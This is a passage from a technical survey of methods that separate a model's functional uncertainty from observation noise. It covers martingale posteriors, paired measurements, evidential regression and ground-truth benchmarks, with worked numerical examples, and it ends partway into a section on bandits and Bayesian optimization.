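where the average is over the model's own prediction for reading k + 1. A simulated reading may move the prediction either way, but the average move must be zero. Exact Bayesian predictions satisfy the condition. If a model violates it, predictions can drift during a rollout even though no real data have arrived.

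A network whose predictions don't depend on the order of its context can still violate the condition, as a three-outcome counterexample from Mittal and colleagues shows. In their example, the predicted probability of a 0 after a first outcome of 1 is 1/3, but simulating the second outcome raises the average to 5/6.

Ignoring order also increases the computation that rollouts need. In a transformer whose context points all attend to each other, each new point changes the internal representation of every earlier one, and Mittal and colleagues give the computation for T steps as order T³. A causal transformer, in which each point attends only to earlier ones, can reuse stored results and needs order T². In their Gaussian process tests, the causal version predicted about equally well at the sequence lengths used in training and about 10% better at longer ones.

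The martingale condition does not guarantee a correct split either. A network that predicted N(0, 1.25) regardless of context would satisfy the condition exactly. Its simulated readings would be independent, so their average would converge to 0 in every rollout and the estimated functional variance would be zero. A rollout measures how strongly the network responds to new readings, so the estimate is accurate only if the network responds to them correctly.

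### Martingale posteriors for tabular networks

Statisticians call the distribution of results across such rollouts a martingale posterior. TabPFN violates the martingale condition, and running it afresh for every simulated reading is slow. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, therefore run the network only once. Its output is the starting distribution P₀, and a simple formula replaces the network from then on:

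Pₖ = (1 − αₖ) Pₖ₋₁ + αₖ Hₖ

Here Hₖ is a narrow distribution around the reading just drawn. Because that reading came from Pₖ₋₁, the average of Hₖ over all possible readings is Pₖ₋₁, so the martingale condition holds exactly. The weight αₖ falls as readings accumulate, but more slowly with more input variables, because functions of many variables take more data to learn.

Stopping early makes the intervals too narrow. Nagler and Rügamer calculate that with 200 real readings, ten input variables and 1,000 simulated readings, the intervals would have 62% of their proper width. With their default of 50 simulated readings, the same formula gives 24%. They compensate by increasing the weights. The whole procedure takes seconds.

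The method is fast, but its update formula uses nothing about the input x except P₀. If the predictions at two inputs have the same shape and differ only in width, the method assigns the same share of the variance to functional uncertainty at both. If one of two such inputs has functional variance 0.01 and noise variance 1, and the other has functional variance 0.25 and noise variance 0.01, the method would report almost four times as much functional variance at the first, where there is almost nothing left to learn. The method can give reasonable intervals for a mean if noise is similar everywhere, but an agent cannot use it to identify which inputs are merely noisy.

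In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) generate each new row by picking an input at random from the rows so far and sampling its outcome from TabPFN. At the end of each rollout, they fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the real and simulated rows. The distribution of its coefficients across rollouts is the posterior. Ng and colleagues argue that the martingale condition is sufficient for a valid result but not necessary. They instead check whether the coefficients settle as rollouts lengthen, whether the intervals shrink with more real data, and how often the intervals contain the true value. Only the last check could expose a split between functional uncertainty and noise that is stable but wrong, and it requires knowing the true value.

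Their choice of inputs suits coefficients that describe a whole population, but it would understate uncertainty about f(x) at an unfamiliar input. In the earlier Gaussian process example with one reading, the functional variance one length scale from the measured input is 0.82. Unlimited simulated readings at the measured input would lower it only to 0.63, so the variance of the predicted mean there across rollouts would be just 0.18. To recover the full 0.82, the readings have to be simulated at the unfamiliar input itself.

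Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation by looking at how the network's predictions changed as the real data came in. Let gₖ be the predicted probability of some event after k observations, and let Δₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁. Their estimate of the functional variance of that probability is Vₙ/n, where

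Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k²Δₖ²

The k-th observation typically changes a Bayesian estimate by an amount of order 1/k. Multiplying each change by k puts the changes on the same scale, so their average size indicates how far the estimate would still move with more data. The method needs n passes through the network, one for each context length. Subtracting the functional variance from the total variance gives the noise variance.

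For the predicted mean in the weighing example, this formula gives 0.087 on average after nine readings, close to the correct 0.1. But it averages only nine squared moves, so the estimate from a single dataset is typically off by about half. The estimate also depends on the order of the rows, which is arbitrary in most tables. The supporting theorem applies for large n and replaces the martingale condition with a weaker one, which lets the predictions drift if the drifts cancel over time. Fortini and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on sequences of coin tosses was consistent with their conditions. For TabPFN, the evidence is how often its intervals contain the true value.

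### Training on pairs of measurements

Repeated real measurements remove the need to trust the network's own updates. Johnson and colleagues collect two independent outcomes for each input and train a network on the loss

−log p(y₁, y₂ | x)

The network predicts y₁ from x, and then y₂ from x and y₁. They compare it to a student who may look at a classmate's answer. Looking helps only a student who does not already know the answer, so the improvement measures ignorance. For a possible outcome y, the variance of its true probability around the prediction is

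p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

where p(y | y, x) is the probability of y as the second outcome when the first was also y. For a fair coin, this gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin that always lands the same way, it gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The formula is correct only if the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Johnson and colleagues weaken this requirement. With a separate set of paired outcomes, but not with single outcomes, they can construct informative confidence intervals for the true probability without assumptions about the process, even when the model is miscalibrated.

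Ahdritz and colleagues extend the approach to k outcomes per input. A model is k-th-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the predicted mixture matches the observed distribution of k-outcome samples. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1. As k grows, the guarantee approaches full higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. Their simplest procedure needs no new network. It groups an already calibrated model's inputs by prediction and estimates the mixture within each group from the repeated outcomes.

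The data this requires grow as the number of possible outcomes to the power k, which is a serious obstacle for regression. Dividing y into 100 bins gives 10,000 possible pairs and a million possible triples. A regression network can avoid the problem by predicting a bivariate normal distribution for two readings at the same input, with one mean, one variance and one covariance. The covariance estimates the functional variance, including error from a poorly chosen model.

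One has to fit that covariance on pairs not used to fit the mean. If a flexible network passes exactly through the average of each training pair, the two residuals are equal and opposite, and their product averages minus half the noise variance. Held-out pairs do not have this bias. With a fixed budget, however, measuring every input twice halves the number of different inputs, which leaves less information about the shape of the function.

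### Labels from a simulator

A PFN learns from synthetic functions, so its trainer knows the noiseless value f(x) and the noise variance behind each reading, which real data never include. Bergna and colleagues use both as training labels. They fine-tune TabPFN v2.5, or a similar network called TabICL, with two output heads. The signal head gives a probability πⱼ for each of 999 bins of f(x), with centres cⱼ. The noise head gives a single variance, s². At test time, the network receives only the noisy context and the new input, as any PFN does.

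To predict a reading, the decoupled PFN spreads each possible signal value out by normal noise, an operation called convolution. The probability that y falls between a and b is

Σⱼ πⱼ [Φ((b − cⱼ)/s) − Φ((a − cⱼ)/s)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose the signal head gives −1 and 1 a probability of one half each, and s² = 0.25. The functional variance is 1 and the total variance is 1.25. A reading between 0.5 and 1.5 has probability 0.68 if the signal is 1 and 0.001 if it is −1, so its overall probability is 0.34.

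Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Signal loss:** minus the log of the probability in the bin that contains the true f(x).
- **Noise loss:** the squared difference between log s² and the log of the true noise variance.
- **Reading loss:** minus the log of the predicted probability density at the noisy y.

The signal and noise losses fix the split, while the reading loss keeps the prediction for y accurate.

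If the context leaves the noise variance equally likely to be 0.25 or 4, the logarithm in the noise loss makes the loss smallest at their geometric mean, 1. The correct value under the law of total variance is their ordinary average, 2.125. The noise head therefore tends to understate the noise when its level is uncertain, and the reading loss pushes the estimate back up. Bergna and colleagues accordingly describe the combined prediction as an approximation to the full Bayesian one.

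The split is correct only if the synthetic tasks resemble the real one. The earlier models A and B both predict N(0, 1.25), but A has functional variance 0.25 and noise variance 1, while B has the values reversed. If one network is trained only on synthetic tasks generated from A and another only on tasks generated from B, they make the same prediction for y at an unfamiliar input but give functional variances of 0.25 and 1. After nine readings there, these fall to 0.077 and 0.027, however widely the readings scatter, because each prior fixes the noise variance.

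A broader prior lets the network infer the noise level from the context. Bergna and colleagues generate smooth functions from Gaussian processes and others from chains of cause and effect, usually with noise whose level varies across inputs. But their noise is always normal and independent, so the prior excludes an instrument that occasionally gives a wild reading and the workshop scale whose errors all depend on an unrecorded temperature.

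There is a parallel in classification, with labels that come from people instead of a simulator. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train an aleatoric head to match the disagreement among annotators and an epistemic head to match the size of the model's own errors. The heads share no trainable parameters, but this separation was not enough on its own, because the epistemic head's output stayed roughly constant across inputs when it didn't have the errors as a target.

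### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train an ordinary network to output both uncertainties in one pass, with neither repeated measurements nor labels for the noiseless function. For each input, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the unknown mean μ and noise variance σ²:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

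μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

The prediction is γ, and the two variances are

noise variance = β/(α − 1)

functional variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

So ν is the ratio of noise variance to functional variance. One can think of it as the number of virtual readings the estimate of the mean is based on. In the weighing example, it should be n + 1, one for each real reading and one for the prior.

Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for y, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The training loss is its negative log-likelihood plus a penalty,

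λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

which lowers the virtual counts where the prediction is wrong. On a housing dataset, a prediction took 0.85 milliseconds, compared with 3.35 for an ensemble of five networks. Amini and colleagues also report log-likelihoods that matched or beat those of ensembles and dropout on nine datasets. But log-likelihood scores only the total prediction, so it says nothing about the split.

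*Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) applies the method to a CNP. The encoder and the averaging step stay the same, but the decoder outputs the four evidential numbers for each target instead of a mean and a variance. The paper changes the penalty to |y − γ|(ν + α + 1/β) and adds a second penalty, ν times the distance from the target to the nearest context point. The distance penalty makes the model's functional uncertainty high far from the data. Training is also less sensitive to outliers with the Student-t distribution than with the usual normal distribution.

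**What the loss leaves open.** Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the Student-t distribution has only three parameters. It depends on β and ν only through the combination

c = β(1 + ν)/ν

Many pairs of β and ν therefore give exactly the same likelihood. With α = 3 and c = 2.5, the total variance is 1.25. Setting ν = 4 gives a noise variance of 1 and a functional variance of 0.25, as in model A. Setting ν = 0.25 gives model B.

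Only the penalty differs between them, and the penalty used by Amini and colleagues is always lower for a smaller ν. At its minimum, ν is zero and all the variance counts as functional, whatever the data. In practice, training stops before ν reaches zero. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve x³ with a noise standard deviation of 3. The reported noise standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3. They found that ν depended mainly on how quickly the fit converged at each input, because large early errors reduce ν.

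The penalty of Pandey and Yu has a different minimum, because its 1/β term grows as ν approaches zero. For a target at a context point, where the distance penalty vanishes, the best value is

ν = 1/√c

This value is also not a count of readings, and it depends on the units of y. With c = 2.5, ν is 0.63 and 61% of the variance is classed as functional. Recording the same readings in units a tenth as large would raise c to 250 and the functional share to 94%. Pandey and Yu report that ν grew as they added context pixels to an image, and attribute this to the model retrieving more of what it had learned from other images. But c falls as the predictions become more certain, so ν would grow even if it contained no information about the split between functional uncertainty and noise.

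Other critics reach the same conclusion by different arguments. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) discusses evidence that the supposed functional uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. It finds that the methods work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that adding genuine model uncertainty helps but requires more computation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the output does not match how a fitted prediction would vary across fresh training sets. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, an evidential classifier gave high uncertainty at inputs where it fitted well.

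Defenders mostly accept the mathematics but argue that a rough ranking is still useful. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing points to label requires only relative values. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from clicks, states that its loss does not converge to the right distribution and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to obtain a usable proxy. *ELECTRIC* (2026) uses the epistemic output to decide how strongly prior assumptions should shape a CT scan, and also calls such outputs heuristics. A ranking is weaker support for an upper confidence bound, which adds the uncertainty to a predicted mean and therefore needs its actual size.

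Meinert and colleagues propose a repair that uses the width of the Student-t distribution as the noise estimate and 1/√ν as a relative index of functional uncertainty. They also divide each error by that width in the penalty, so that large errors in noisy regions do not by themselves lower ν. This makes the noise estimate more accurate where the function is well known, but the width still includes functional uncertainty where it is poorly known. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a 2026 survey, still warns that the epistemic output of evidential regression does not always behave like a posterior variance.

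Another response is to supervise the evidence directly. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, trained small transformers to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick*, with a separate output for the strength of the evidence. Under the standard evidential loss, and after adjustment for confidence, that output had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of times the preceding eight characters occurred in the training text. When Wang supplied these counts as labels for 80% of the contexts, the correlation on the remaining contexts rose to 0.20. Even then, the output was much worse than ordinary entropy at identifying likely errors, because a count of past occurrences was the wrong quantity for that purpose.

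### What each method has to assume

| Method | What fixes the split | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the network | The network updates correctly on simulated readings | One pass per simulated reading |
| Nagler and Rügamer | Functional variance is a set share of the total, given the amount of data and number of inputs | One pass and many cheap updates |
| Fortini and colleagues | Past changes in the prediction indicate the size of future ones | One pass per real reading |
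| Pairs | The two readings have independent noise | A second measurement at each input |
| Decoupled PFN | Real functions and noise resemble the synthetic ones | Fine-tuning, then one pass |
| Evidential regression | The penalty happens to select the right ν | One pass |

Rollouts and the decoupled PFN both derive their estimates of functional variance from the same synthetic prior. If both networks learned that prior perfectly, both methods would give the functional variance under it. Their agreement would show that training had succeeded, but not that the prior suits the real problem.

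Taking pairs of readings at the same input is the only method here that brings in new evidence from the real process, and a few pairs can check any of the other methods. Half the squared difference between the two readings equals the noise variance on average, whatever the function is. If the noise is normal and equally large everywhere, 50 pairs estimate its variance with a standard error of about 20%, which is easily enough to distinguish model A's noise variance of 1 from model B's 0.25.

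## Tests against known functions and known noise

Real data never include the noiseless value f(x), so researchers generate data from known functions and noise levels to check whether a model divides its uncertainty correctly. They can compare the noise estimate with the true noise variance σ²(x), but the epistemic estimate has no such obvious target because researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways.

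### What counts as a correct epistemic estimate

A common Bayesian definition of functional uncertainty is the spread of the model's own posterior, such as the variance between sampled functions. Another is the prediction's excess error, which for squared error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true function. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) propose posterior risk instead in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Posterior risk is the expected loss of the model's prediction, averaged over all the functions that remain plausible after seeing the data. Each function is weighted by a "reference posterior", which is computed by applying Bayes' rule to the prior that generated the true function. The reference posterior depends on the data and how they arose, but not on the model under test.

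Let m and v be the mean and variance of f(x) under the reference posterior, and let a be the model's prediction. The prediction error has three pieces:

y − a = (y − f(x)) + (f(x) − m) + (m − a)

Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, as in the law of total variance, and leaves

posterior risk = σ²(x) + v + (a − m)²

The first term is the noise, and the other two make up the epistemic part. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap, which is zero only if the model predicts m.

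In the weighing example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and nine readings average zero, so that m = 0 and v = 0.1. A model that predicts 0.5 has a posterior risk of 1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.35, of which 0.35 is epistemic. The table compares the three definitions in other cases.

| Case | Variance of the model's own posterior | Squared error against the true function | Epistemic part of posterior risk |
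|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, nine readings averaging 0, true weight 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Exact model, no readings, true weight 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble that predicts the average reading, one reading of 2, true weight 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Straight line fitted to unlimited noiseless data from x², at x = 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With no readings, the exact model predicts 0, which happens to be correct, so its squared error is zero.

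The straight line is a confident, underfitted model. It predicts 1/3 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. With unlimited data, a reference posterior that allows curves has no variance, so the epistemic part consists entirely of the deployment gap. The Bayesian definition includes none of this gap, because the line's misfit is included in its noise estimate.

The squared error against the true function is a noisy version of posterior risk. If a model predicts the posterior mean m, this error equals the posterior variance v times the square of a standard normal draw, and the logarithm of such a square has a standard deviation of 2.2. If the logarithm of v has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, even a perfect estimate of v would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A weak correlation with realized errors is therefore poor evidence against an epistemic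 estimate.

The right target also depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the deployment gap, because it is part of the expected error. For an agent choosing where to measure, v is more useful, because the straight line would stay straight even with more data. Posterior risk is always defined relative to a particular prior over functions. Real data don't come with a prior, so posterior risk can be used as the correct value in a test only when the tester generated the functions.

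### Seventeen methods on thirteen datasets

Wizgall and colleagues took 13 public data tables with 4 to 21 inputs, kept the inputs and discarded the real outcomes. For each task they drew a new function from one of three priors: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees, or a neural network with 50 hidden units. They added normal noise of known variance and trained the methods on the resulting data. To get the reference posterior, they conditioned the same prior on the same data, exactly for Gaussian processes and by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling for the other two. In a check of these posteriors, their 90% intervals contained the true value at about 90% of the test points.

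The noise was constant, rose smoothly in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either came from the whole range of the data or excluded the outermost fifth, which still supplied a fifth of the test points. This made 312 combinations, each repeated ten times.

The 17 methods included Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. Wizgall and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the likelihood of held-out outcomes. That likelihood depends on the total variance but not on how it is split between functional uncertainty and noise, so tuning did not favor a correct split. They then scored each estimate by its rank correlation with the known answer, where 1 means the method put the test inputs in exactly the right order.

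The noise estimates scored between 0.42 and 0.86, and the epistemic estimates between 0.16 and 0.69. A variational latent Gaussian process and a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) were best on both. The first uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. It limits the weights in each layer so that inputs far apart in the data stay far apart inside the network. The lowest epistemic scores came from an evidential network and from a method that trains a second network to predict the errors of the first.

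Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with v alone than with the full epistemic part, which is v plus the deployment gap. The estimates therefore left out part of the error in the methods' predictions. All the estimates agreed only weakly with the squared error against the true function, but a perfect estimate might have done so too.

Methods ranked similarly across priors, noise patterns and coverage settings, and the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. Methods did rank better on functions that suited them. For example, tree methods had an average rank of 9.0 on functions made of trees and 12.8 on the others.

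The scores are a limited guide to decisions. An estimate ten times too large at every input can still score 1, but an upper confidence bound depends on the estimate's actual size. The scores also depend on the number of sampled functions. According to Wizgall and colleagues, random error in the estimated variance limits the rank correlation to about 0.7 with ten draws, the number of members in their deep ensembles, and to 0.97 with 128 draws, the number they used for dropout. Each method also has its own target, because the deployment gap depends on the method's predictions. A method that predicts accurately has a small gap and needs only to estimate v.

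Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether SNGP's limit on the weights would help other networks. It raised the correlation with the epistemic part of posterior risk by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that read their estimate from a single network's features, but did not help deep ensembles or dropout. The limit also at least halved those four methods' squared prediction error, so better predictions may explain some of the gain. For the two of them that fit a posterior to the last layer's weights, better preservation of distances explained more of the improvement in tracking v than better accuracy did.

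### Retraining on fresh data

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current epistemic estimates are incomplete in a more basic way. They imagine repeating the whole experiment many times, each time drawing a new dataset and training again from new random weights. The model's average squared error against the true function then comes from bias, the distance from the true function to the average prediction across repetitions, and variance, the spread of the predictions around that average. Part of the variance comes from the data and part from the training procedure, such as the starting weights.

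Their test function is

f(x) = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³))

with noise variance x⁴. Between 0 and 0.4 the curve completes more than seven waves and there is almost no noise. At x = 0.2, for example, the noise standard deviation is 0.04. To the right of 0.4 the curve is simple and the noise is large. A correct split would therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly noise on the right.

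A deep ensemble gave the opposite result on part of the left side. Regularization kept its members from fitting the waves, so their noise estimates included the misfit. The members also made similar errors, so the variance between their predictions stayed low where the mean prediction was wrong. The straight-line example showed the same problem, but these networks are flexible enough to represent the true curve. Jiménez and colleagues stress that flexibility does not remove bias, because learning from limited data requires some regularization.

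To measure the variance, they trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ten members of an ordinary deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the training procedure, and it was smaller than the variance across the 200 networks. Bootstrapped ensembles resample the data and so should capture some of the missing variance, but their estimates were also too low. Jiménez and colleagues found the same underestimation with every method they tried, on synthetic and real data. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

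Retraining also has a weakness as a standard, as in the weighing example. The exact Bayesian estimate after n readings is their sum divided by n + 1. For a fixed true weight, the estimate's variance across repeated experiments is n/(n + 1)². Its squared bias, averaged over the prior, is 1/(n + 1)².

| Readings | Variance across repetitions | Average squared bias | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
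| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With no readings, the estimate is always 0, so it does not vary across retraining runs even though the weight is completely unknown. Wizgall and colleagues similarly object that retraining averages over datasets that might have been collected, so it does not describe what remains uncertain given the actual dataset.

The posterior variance equals the sum of the other two columns. A Bayesian model with the right prior therefore accounts for bias on average, and the claim of Jiménez and colleagues is too strong for that case. But the posterior variance is the same for every true weight. After one reading, the squared bias is 2.25 for a true weight of 3 and 0.06 for a weight of 0.5, but the model gives a variance of 0.5 for both. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves a related limit for classification, that the spread of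 a model's epistemic estimates cannot encode bias if those estimates are calibrated. The paper still argues, in reply to Jiménez and colleagues, that calibrated models can be trusted locally.

### Should the two estimates be uncorrelated?

When the true function is unknown, we can still compare a model's estimates of functional uncertainty and observation noise with each other. If they rise and fall together across inputs, they may be measuring the same thing. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues as part of the evidence that the usual decompositions can produce highly correlated estimates.

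But the true functional variance and noise variance can also be correlated, because noisier readings reduce functional variance less. Nine readings leave a functional variance of 0.1 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.31 if it is 4. If the noisier input had 100 readings instead, its functional variance would be 0.04, lower than that of the less noisy input. The correct correlation therefore depends on where the data are.

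Wizgall and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the true noise variance and the reference posterior's variance, which averaged 0.42 across their tasks. They therefore subtract the true correlation from the correlation between a method's estimates of the two variances, and call the difference excess entanglement.

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, if the target is posterior variance | Excess, if the target is posterior risk |
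|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Except for the evidential trees, the excess is small when measured against posterior variance, which most of these methods try to estimate. In an evidential model, the epistemic estimate is the noise estimate divided by ν. For the boosted trees, dividing by ν hardly changed the ranking of the inputs. The evidential penalty adds to the problem by pushing ν down harder where the noise is larger.

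Natural parameters are another possible source of excess. A network that outputs them computes its mean by multiplying one output by the predicted variance. When ensemble members differ in that output, this multiplication scales the difference, so noisy inputs can appear epistemically uncertain too. With natural parameters, the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.53 for deep ensembles but did not rise for dropout, so Wizgall and colleagues offer the mechanism only as a possible explanation.

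A low correlation does not prove that a method separates functional uncertainty from noise well either, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with any noise estimate. In the benchmark, the methods with the least excess entanglement did not produce the estimates that best matched the known answers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When the correct answer is unknown, another common test is whether epistemic uncertainty is higher on data from a different source. Wizgall and colleagues trained on the inputs of white wines and then predicted on red wines. The score is the probability that a random red wine gets a higher epistemic estimate than a random white one, so guessing gives 0.5.

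Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and simple distance from the training data scored 0.98. Methods ranked similarly on this task and in the main benchmark. Wizgall and colleagues then kept only red and white wines at matching distances, about 134 of each. Deep ensembles scored highest, at 0.67, while the variational latent Gaussian process fell to 0.53. The agreement with the main benchmark's ranking largely disappeared.

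Where the true functions came from a Gaussian process, the true posterior variance is known. It was typically 1.36 times as high on the matched red wines as on the matched white ones, and ranking wines by it would score 0.64 at detecting the shift. The deep ensemble scored 0.645 on the same tasks, so it detected the shift about as well as the true variance would. Yet among wines at a given distance, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true variance, compared with 0.90 for the variational latent Gaussian process. A method can therefore detect a new group of inputs well but rank individual inputs poorly. These results cover only one shift and a small matched sample, but they show that a shift-detection test can place two methods in the opposite order from their accuracy on individual inputs.

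### Ten outcomes at once

*The Neural Testbed* had already used known functions in 2021, and the table breaks down its results by method. Osband and colleagues drew the true functions from random neural networks and averaged the divergence between the predictions and the true probabilities over many such functions. This average estimates the average epistemic part of posterior risk under logarithmic loss, without the need to compute a posterior.

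| Method | Error on one outcome | Error on ten outcomes together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling of the weights | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten outcomes as independent, so its error on ten should be about ten times its error on one. The deep ensemble, dropout and the variational network did little better, so the correlations they predicted were of little use. A hypermodel, which generates a network's weights from a random index, did clearly better. An ensemble whose members each include a fixed random function, as epinets also do, was clearly better too. Adding these functions to an otherwise identical ensemble helped most when there were few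 training points.

Langevin sampling, which approaches exact Bayesian inference if run long enough, had the lowest error. It also needed orders of magnitude more computation than the competing methods, so Osband and colleagues left it out of their tests on bandit problems with 1,000 actions. In those tests, regret was highly correlated with the error in predicting ten outcomes jointly, but not significantly correlated with the error in predicting one. These were all classification problems, and the networks that generated them had the same architecture as the learners. When Osband and colleagues varied the width and activation function of the generating networks, the methods' ranking by joint score changed little.

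### Audits of prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues showed that a prior-data fitted network (PFN) closely matches the exact Bayesian prediction under its training prior on small Gaussian process problems. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) later tested a current architecture on more realistic tables, with correlated inputs of mixed types. They generated class labels from a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units, trained a large version of the tabular model TabICL from scratch on this prior, and compared it with a reference from 24 MCMC chains per task.

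The reference was still better, but only slightly. The gap was largest for context sizes that were rare in training. The PFN deviated most on small contexts when training drew all sizes equally often, and most on large contexts when training favoured small ones.

No exact prediction is available for the priors of production models, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several PFNs independently and compared them. Averaging their predictions removes the errors on which they differ but leaves the errors they share. To illustrate with squared error, if the exact prediction is 1 and two PFNs predict 1.2 and 1.6, their average squared error is 0.20, while their mean prediction, 1.4, has a squared error of 0.16. Averaging removes 0.04, which is the variance between the two predictions, but nobody could detect the remaining 0.16 from their disagreement.

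The PFNs still disagreed when they were larger or trained on more data, and averaging up to eight of them consistently improved predictions. Their disagreement measures how far training is from converging on a single predictor. This is different from the functional uncertainty that remains because the context is finite, which even an exact Bayesian prediction would have.

The audit also scores predictions for one outcome at a time, so it does not directly test the split between functional uncertainty and observation noise. A PFN that matched the exact prediction for every context would produce correct rollouts, but small errors add up, because the KL divergence of a joint prediction is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. An error of 0.01 nats per reading becomes 1 nat over 100 readings.

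Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with default Gaussian processes on known test functions. The comparison has no exact posterior, because the Gaussian processes are themselves fitted models. On the wing-weight function with 400 points, TabPFN's intervals were wider than the noise alone required. With a noise standard deviation of 0.005, their average width corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.021, while the actual error was 0.013. Subtracting the noise variance from the square of each leaves a variance for functional uncertainty that is almost three times the squared error it should match. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation implied by the intervals and the actual error are both 0.057.

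The Gaussian process was badly overconfident on the buckling problem. Its error was about 15 times the standard deviation implied by its average interval width, and the spread of its posterior gave almost no indication of the poor fit.

### Larger networks

The reference posterior does not depend on the size of the network under test, so a correct epistemic estimate should not change just because units are added. But Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, cite earlier findings that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow, an effect they call epistemic collapse. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Fellaji and Pennerath found this in Bayesian neural networks.

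Averaging inside each network could make an ensemble of large networks give a lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty than an ensemble of small ones trained on the same data. Suppose a large network behaves like the average of M small networks whose errors are independent. If the small networks' predictions have a variance of 1 across random starts, the large networks' predictions have a variance of 1/M. With M = 100, the large ensemble's estimate would be a hundredth of the small ensemble's.

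Christensen and colleagues report that in medical imaging, total uncertainty almost equals the noise estimate when all the sampled networks predict nearly the same thing, so the two carry the same information. They tested 19 combinations of noise and epistemic methods on three datasets. For most combinations, the estimate that theory recommends for a task did better than the one it does not recommend. Ensembles of five networks performed best overall. All the networks had about 16 million parameters, so the experiment does not test the effect of network size.

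In the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, deeper networks preserved the distances between inputs less well within each dataset, with a pooled rank correlation of −0.57. This can cause methods that estimate uncertainty from a network's features, such as epinets, to treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar. The evidence is limited because the tuning procedure set the depth and no network had more than four residual blocks.

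Collapse is not universal. The disagreement that Hülskamp and colleagues found between independently trained PFNs survived increases in model size.

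## Experiments in bandits, Bayesian optimization and active learning

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A has a predicted mean of 1.0, with a functional standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. Option B has a predicted mean of 0.8, with a functional standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The choice depends on the acquisition rule and on which variance the programmer supplies to it:

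| Rule | A, total variance | B, total variance | A, functional variance | B, functional variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Expected improvement | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 57% | 43% | 65% | 35% |

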